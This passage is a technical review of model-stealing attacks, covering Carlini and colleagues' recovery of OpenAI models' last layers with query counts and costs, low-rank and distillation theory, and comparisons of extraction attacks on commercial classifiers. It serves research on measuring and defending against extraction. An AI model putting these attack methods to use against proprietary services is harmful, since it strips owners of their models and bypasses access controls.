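Carlini and colleagues set themselves a much narrower goal, which made exact measurement possible. They recovered the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling access to, with the company's permission. A language model condenses a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

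$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Since $l$ is much larger than $h$, the logits can't vary freely. For example, a model with two hidden numbers and four tokens might have a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden numbers (1, 0) give the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and (0, 1) give (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt with hidden numbers (2, 3) gives (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. After two independent lists of logits, every further list is a combination of those two, which reveals that the width is 2.

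On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent answers rose with each query until it reached 2,048. The estimated width was within one dimension of the true width for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, which nominally has a width of 768, the estimate was 757 because the trained model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, so the researchers rebuilt each list from more restricted answers. Their basic method takes a quarter of a query per logit. Recovering the layer takes about $h$ lists of $l$ logits, or $hl/4$ queries. The layer has $hl$ weights, so the attack needs about 0.25 queries per weight, whatever the width. The efficiency score makes sense again here because the attacker is solving for these particular parameters.

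The table gives upper limits for four of the five OpenAI models the researchers studied. The layer figures for the gpt-3.5 models are estimates because the researchers recovered only those models' widths, which they agreed not to publish.

| Model | Width | Queries to find width | Cost | Queries to recover layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | \$1 | 20 million | \$4 |
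| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | \$2 | 40 million | \$12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | \$200 | 400 million | \$2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | \$800 | 400 million | \$8,000 |

From ada to babbage, the width and the query limits both double. The two gpt-3.5 models have the same query limits, but one costs four times as much to attack as the other.

A model's width is a good measure of how hard its last layer is to steal, but a poor measure for the rest of the model. LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B have widths of 4,096 and 8,192 and share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At a quarter of a query per weight, stealing the last layer would take about 33 million queries for the smaller model and 66 million for the larger one, which has nine times as many parameters. That layer makes up about 2% of the smaller model and 0.4% of the larger one. Carlini and colleagues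 see no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers beneath.

The width an attacker measures can also be misleading. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that, in some designs, the logits spread over more dimensions than the information in them requires. An owner can also inflate the measured width deliberately. As a possible defence, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding noise that barely affected its predictions.

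The number of queries also depends on what the service returns. The attack took 0.25 queries per logit when the service returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Without any probabilities, the paper's best method took 3.7, which the paper shows is within a factor of two of the minimum. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices in the table no longer apply.

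### The rank of a model's outputs

Theorists have extended the idea of width from the next token to whole continuations. They use a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability that the model gives that continuation to that prompt. The rank of the table is the number of linearly independent rows. If a model's continuations depended only on whether the prompt was in English or French, and mixed prompts gave a weighted average of the two, every row would be a combination of the English row and the French row, so the rank would be 2 however many prompts there were.

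In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) prove that an attacker can copy any low-rank language model with a number of queries polynomial in its rank, the size of its vocabulary, the length of the text and $1/\eta$. Here $\eta$ is the largest difference allowed between the probabilities that the copy and the target assign to any event. In each query, the attacker supplies the beginning of a text and receives one randomly chosen continuation. Liu and Moitra call rank a "useful proxy" for the complexity of model stealing.

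"Polynomial" covers a wide range, however. If the number of queries grew with the square of the rank, doubling the rank would quadruple the queries; if it grew with the tenth power, doubling the rank would multiply them by 1,024. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the number of queries.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested whether real models have low rank. They built tables of logits, rather than probabilities, from up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations for several open models, including OLMo, Llama and Gemma. Low-rank tables approximated these well, though not exactly, and the approximation hardly changed as the tables grew.

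To quantify this, they split each table into independent components and ranked them by strength. The strength of the $i$-th component fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the table is. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the rank needed for high accuracy grows with the table, and the table becomes astronomically large for long texts. They measured an $\alpha$ of 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, just over the threshold, and about 0.374 for a smaller, untrained OLMo model.

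Training changed the result without changing the number of parameters, so rank reflects what a model has learned, unlike parameter count or VC dimension. Rank also depends only on the outputs, so an owner couldn't raise it by duplicating hidden units.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that an attacker who receives logits can copy an exactly low-rank model with polynomially many queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that are only approximately low-rank, provided the approximation error falls quickly as the rank $d$ increases. In the paper's test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the error fell only as about $d^{-0.1}$, far too slowly for the theorem to apply, since halving the error takes 1,024 times the rank. A simplified version of the method worked to some extent on an 8-million-parameter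 model that writes children's stories. The copy, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable sentences such as "One day was a little girl".

Low rank makes a model easy to steal only if the attacker can choose the queries. Even a model of rank 2 can contain patterns that researchers believe no efficient method can learn from random samples of its text. The guarantees therefore do not cover a company that buys transcripts, because it did not choose the prompts in them. The more immediate problem for an owner is that the main theorems do not give exponents, so the owner cannot use a measured rank to estimate how many queries a theft would take.

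### Distillation scaling laws

A more practical approach is to train many copies and fit a curve to the results, as with learning curves for classifiers. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. They call the target the teacher and the copy the student.

They measure quality by loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%, and lower is better. In ordinary training on text, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens follows

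$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to experiments. Busbridge and colleagues predict a student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss.

That list does not include the teacher's size. One set of experiments held the students fixed and varied how the teachers divided a computing budget between parameters and training text. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even if one was larger and the other had trained on more text. This weakens the case for both ratios, because each divides by a quantity that affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The result also fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, where a target's accuracy explained the results better than its size.

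The results for image classifiers and language models differ on fidelity. Attackers with suitable photographs copied the more accurate image classifiers more closely. Among language models, the gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities widened as the teacher improved, in every case that Busbridge and colleagues tested. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a student with a higher loss. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, meaning that the student can't represent or learn what the teacher does. Up to that point, a stronger language model can therefore be harder to match but better to learn from.

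An owner could in principle use the law to measure how hard a model is to steal. The owner would fix the student's size and a target loss, then solve for the number of tokens the student must learn from. Dividing this by the number of tokens the same student would need in ordinary training would show how useful a teacher's token is compared with a token of plain text. Busbridge and colleagues find that teaching saves tokens only up to a limit that grows with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training does at least as well, so the ratio would depend on the loss chosen. If the student can't reach that loss, the number of tokens is undefined.

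Their published curve doesn't describe theft from a commercial service, however. The students were trained from scratch on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, while most attackers start with a trained model and see only finished text. The law also estimates how well the student predicts ordinary English web text. That is closer to accuracy than to fidelity, and it is weak evidence of how well the student does at the coding and reasoning that the 2026 campaigns reportedly targeted.

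A version for theft would need new experiments in which copies start from a public model, are trained on answers sampled from the target, and are tested on the relevant ability. The target's owner could run these experiments without knowing anything about an attacker's model, by using a strong public model as the student. The resulting token count would need updating whenever a better public model appeared, since copying the same target would then probably take fewer queries.

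## The same attacks ranked by different measures

Ranking attacks by number of queries can give the opposite order to ranking them by queries per parameter, as it does for the first three attacks below. All four attacks below come from the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, and each trains a substitute model.

- Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind.
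- Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy and colleagues, copied a classifier of Caltech-256 objects by sending it photographs from other collections.
- Krishna and colleagues copied BERT-based models with text from Wikipedia. The table uses their attack on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.
- DFME, the attack introduced in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from a generator that it trained along the way.

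The ranks in brackets run from the lowest ratio to the highest.

| Attack | Queries | Target's parameters | Training examples | Queries per parameter | Queries per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 6,400 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 0.11 (3rd) | 0.13 (1st) |
| Knockoff Nets | 60,000 | 21 million | 23,000 | 0.0029 (2nd) | 2.6 (3rd) |
| BERT, on MNLI | 392,702 | 345 million | 392,702 | 0.0011 (1st) | 1 (2nd) |
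| DFME | 20 million | 21 million | 50,000 | 0.95 (4th) | 400 (4th) |

Dividing query counts by the target's parameter count reverses the order of the first three attacks. The BERT attack used 61 times as many queries as Papernot and colleagues did, but its target has 5,750 times as many parameters. Dividing by the number of training examples instead keeps Papernot and colleagues' attack first and swaps the other two. DFME comes last on every measure.

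Some of these ranks are uncertain because the parameter counts are the survey's estimates. The count for MetaMind's classifier is especially uncertain because the service chose the design and kept it secret. *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists a "parameter size" of about 100 million for the same attack. If this is the number of parameters in the target, the ratio falls to 0.00006 and the attack moves from third place to first.

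The ranks also depend on which experiment represents each attack. In their main comparison, Krishna and colleagues set the number of queries equal to the size of the training set, so the BERT attack scores 1 on every task. Knockoff Nets would score 10 if it sent 60,000 queries to the 200-species bird classifier, which has about 6,000 training images. Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on an eye disease classifier with 85,108 retina images for training, where the same 60,000 queries would score 0.7, ahead of the BERT attack. *Data-Free Model Extraction* sets a default of 2 million queries for its other dataset, SVHN house numbers. This is 0.095 queries per parameter, just ahead of the attack by Papernot and colleagues.

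Attacks on a single target rank in the same order whether queries are divided by parameters or by training examples, because both numbers are fixed. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 has 21 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, so any attack on it scores 420 times as high per training example as per parameter. An attack that uses ten times as many queries as another scores ten times as high on both measures. Dividing by the fewest queries that could confirm the target also preserves the order, since that number is fixed too. The choice of denominator can change the ranking only when the targets differ, and then the attacks usually differ in other ways too.

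### Unequal conditions

The four attacks had different information to work with, and their copies were not equally good.

| Attack | Target's answers | Attacker's inputs | Accuracy of target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | labels | a few digits and altered versions of them | 92–95% | 61–89% fidelity |
| Knockoff Nets | probabilities | photographs from other collections | 78.8% | 76.2% accuracy |
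| BERT, on MNLI | probabilities | altered Wikipedia sentences | 85.8% | 77.8% accuracy |
| DFME | probabilities | generated images | 95.5% | 88.1% accuracy |

Unlike the others, Papernot and colleagues wanted a substitute for preparing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They write that their method of generating queries is not designed to maximise the substitute's accuracy. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the altered images wrong, so the substitute served its purpose. An accurate copy might have taken many more than 6,400 queries, so the attack's low count partly reflects a lower standard of accuracy.

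The type of answer a model returns matters more in some attacks than in others. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the MNLI attack with labels alone, the copy's accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 77.1%. *MEGEX* (2021), which adapts DFME to services that explain their predictions, reports a much larger effect from gradients on CIFAR-10. After a million queries, the copy made with gradients was 72.1% accurate and the one made without them was 33.6% accurate, though gradients made no difference on SVHN.

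The attacker's data can suit one target and not another. According to Atli and colleagues, 42% of the Caltech-256 classes also appear in ImageNet, compared with 1% of the bird species and none of the retina classes. An attacker with ImageNet photographs therefore already has pictures of many objects that the Caltech-256 classifier recognises. When Atli and colleagues repeated Knockoff Nets, their copy of the retina classifier reached only three quarters of its target's accuracy (53.5%, compared with 71.1%). The target's size and number of training examples don't measure how well the attacker's images fit the target's task.

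### One score for model and task

If size and task both affect difficulty, one score might correct for both. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest including the complexity of both the model and the data, but they give no formula. The simplest candidate divides the number of queries $Q$ by the product of the target's parameters $P$ and its training examples $T$:

$$\frac{Q}{P\,T}.$$

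The scores, multiplied by a billion for readability, are 2.9 for BERT, about 120 for Knockoff Nets, 2,100 for Papernot and colleagues and 19,000 for DFME. This ranking is the same as the one by queries per parameter, because the parameter counts differ by a factor of up to 5,750 and the training set sizes by a factor of only 17. For BERT, $Q$ and $T$ are equal, so they cancel and the score depends only on the size of the model.

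Using the product assumes that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to both quantities, so a target with twice the parameters and twice the training examples should take four times as many queries. The CIFAR-10 experiments contradict this, because the ResNet-34 trained from scratch took fewer queries to copy with 90% fidelity than SimpleNet, a smaller model trained on the same images. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data, so the product often corrects twice for much the same thing.

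A more flexible formula gives the two quantities different weights:

$$\frac{Q}{P^{a}\,T^{1-a}}.$$

This measure is queries per training example when $a=0$ and queries per parameter when $a=1$. The order of the first three attacks depends on the weight $a$.

| $a$ | Papernot and colleagues | Knockoff Nets | BERT | Order, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1 | Papernot, BERT, Knockoff |
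| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.066 | BERT, Papernot, Knockoff |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.086 | 0.034 | BERT, Knockoff, Papernot |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | BERT, Knockoff, Papernot |

Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 swaps two of the attacks in the ranking, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either value. To estimate the weights, researchers would have to copy many targets to the same fidelity while varying size and task separately. The two exponents need not add up to 1, and they probably differ between kinds of attack. Attacks that solve for the parameters would need an exponent close to 1 for $P$ and close to 0 for $T$. For attacks that train a substitute, the CIFAR-10 results suggest an exponent close to 0 for $P$, in which case a combined score would depend almost entirely on $T$.

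### What a theft costs

Attacks can also be ranked by how much their queries cost in money, which requires no theory of difficulty. Yu and colleagues attacked models on commercial services and recorded this cost. They chose queries near the boundaries between classes and trained substitute models, starting from pretrained networks. For four of the targets, the table gives the largest number of queries for which they list a price.

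| Target | Queries | Cost | Cost per 1,000 | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive images (Clarifai) | 1,500 | \$1.80 | \$1.20 | 92.10% | 91.60% |
| Facial emotions (Face++) | 2,000 | \$1.00 | \$0.50 | 72.10% | 70.76% |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | 2,150 | \$2.15 | \$1.00 | 77.93% | 76.05% |
| Flowers (Microsoft) | 2,550 | \$7.65 | \$3.00 | 90.69% | 88.14% |

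The emotion classifier took more queries to steal than the offensive-image classifier but cost only slightly more than half as much. Yu and colleagues had trained the two Microsoft models themselves, one on 39,000 traffic signs and the other on 6,146 flowers. The flower classifier took 1.2 times as many queries as the traffic-sign classifier, 3.6 times as much money and 7.5 times as many queries per training example.

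The cost of an attacker's queries matters to an owner setting prices, but it is no better than the query count as a measure of difficulty. If every service charged the same amount per query, ranking attacks by cost would give the same order as ranking them by query count. Because prices differ, a company can make its model look harder to steal by charging more. Services also charge by different units. Krishna and colleagues estimated their costs by counting every 1,000 characters of input as a separate unit, so one long passage could cost as much as several short sentences.

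The bill also excludes the work of training the substitute and finding a suitable design and settings for it, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out. These costs can outweigh savings on queries. On the flower classifier, the method of Papernot and colleagues reached 81.76% accuracy with 2,550 queries, and Yu and colleagues report reaching the same accuracy with 2,000. To save those 550 queries, worth \$1.65, the attacker has to run an optimisation for each image before sending it, and the comparison omits the cost of that computation.

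To judge whether theft pays, one would compare its full cost with the cost of building a model:

$$\text{relative cost}=\frac{\text{queries}+\text{data}+\text{training}+\text{design}}{\text{cost of building an equally good model}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that stealing the model is cheaper than building it from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues regard the price of building a model from scratch as an open question, so in most cases nobody can calculate the ratio.

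The words "equally good" make a large difference. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the 392,702 MNLI queries would cost \$388, or about a tenth of a cent each. If the developer would otherwise have people label all 392,702 training examples, theft saves money whenever a label costs more than that. But the copy was only 77.8% accurate, and they reached 81.9% by training on just 39,270 real examples. Compared with labeling that smaller set, theft saves on labels only if each one costs more than about a cent. The attacker also has to train on ten times as many examples, but can take text from Wikipedia, while the developer has to obtain suitable pairs of sentences.

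### Comparing like with like

In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank attacks across papers because too many conditions differ. They recommend comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity, in addition to plotting fidelity against queries.

Attacks are hard to rank across papers because the same attack can give different results in each. DFME's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.1% accurate after 20 million queries in the original paper. When *MEGEX* repeated the attack with the same number of queries, on a target with the same 95.5% accuracy, the copy reached only 80.6%. With gradients, *MEGEX*'s copy reached 92.3%, so gradients appear to add 4.2 points over the original result and 11.7 over the repeat. The second figure is the better estimate because the same researchers ran both attacks.

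Comparing attacks at a single query count can mislead, even within one paper. Yu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing queries on the same targets. The table gives the accuracy of the copies made with random images and with two methods that alter images to lie near a decision boundary, their own FeatureFool and an earlier one by Carlini and Wagner.

| Target | Queries | Random images | Carlini and Wagner | FeatureFool |
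|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1,290 | 45.30% | 61.25% | 66.91% |
| Traffic signs | 2,150 | 70.03% | 74.94% | 76.05% |
| Flowers | 1,530 | 64.02% | 69.22% | 72.35% |
| Flowers | 2,550 | 79.22% | 89.20% | 88.14% |

On flowers, FeatureFool is ahead of random images after 1,530 queries and slightly behind after 2,550. On traffic signs, its lead shrinks from 22 points to 6. Comparing the number of queries needed to reach the same accuracy is easier to interpret. By interpolation, FeatureFool reaches 70% on traffic signs with about 1,600 queries, roughly a quarter fewer than the 2,150 that random images need.

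A copy can lose accuracy as an attack continues, which complicates comparing attacks at equal accuracy. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) plots accuracy against queries for three data-free attacks, including DFME and DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE's accuracy swings up and down throughout the attack. Researchers who report the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy should therefore specify whether they mean the first time a copy reaches 75% or the point after which it stays there. The first figure suits an attacker who can recognise a good copy and keep it, which requires suitable test images. On CIFAR-100, the gap between DFME and the other two attacks is large enough to show at any reasonable threshold. DFME is less than half as accurate after 30 million queries as the others are after 10 million.

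Comparing attacks on the same targets is simpler than correcting for differences between targets. *CaBaGe* (2024) compares data-free attacks on seven datasets under two query budgets, at most 2 million and more than 8 million. Within each budget, every attack faces the same trained targets, so there is no need to normalize for model size or task complexity. Shafran and colleagues used the targets that Orekondy and colleagues had published with Knockoff Nets, but had to rewrite one of that attack's two methods of choosing queries because no official code existed. When the original target is unavailable, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest training a new one until it performs about as well.

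The same principle can isolate the value of a single kind of answer. For explanations, Oksuz and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta = M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q),$$

where $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows and $Q$ is the query budget. Everything except $e$ stays the same. They cite one attack that came close to this design by training substitutes with and without explanations. The explanations added 1.25 points of accuracy on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.

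### What papers should report

Most of the trouble with the four-attack table comes from missing or estimated figures. Oliynyk and colleagues and Oksuz and colleagues both publish recommendations for reporting. Together with the gaps described above, they suggest that a paper should give:

- the target's design, number of learned parameters and accuracy, and any data used for pretraining;
- the number of examples the target was trained on, without those held back for validation, and the number of classes;
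- the copy's accuracy and fidelity at several query counts, measured on the full standard test set;
- the number of queries after which the copy stopped improving, separately from the budget, with validation queries included;
- the type of answer, how many numbers it contains and how precise they are, and whether one request makes the service run the model more than once;
- the source of the attacker's inputs, any overlap with the target's classes or training images, and any data or pretrained models used without queries;
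- the price per query with its date, and the computing time spent on choosing queries and training substitutes.

A reader can use the first four items to calculate either ratio at any level of fidelity, or to try a new formula. The next two show which attacks are similar enough to compare, and the last lets the reader estimate cost.

Researchers who attack a commercial service cannot report every figure these measures require. Yu and colleagues knew how many images they had uploaded to Microsoft to train two of their target models, so queries per training example can be calculated for those two. Microsoft did not reveal the networks' designs, so the number of queries cannot be compared with model size. Neither ratio can be calculated for the emotion and offensive-image classifiers, which the companies had trained themselves.
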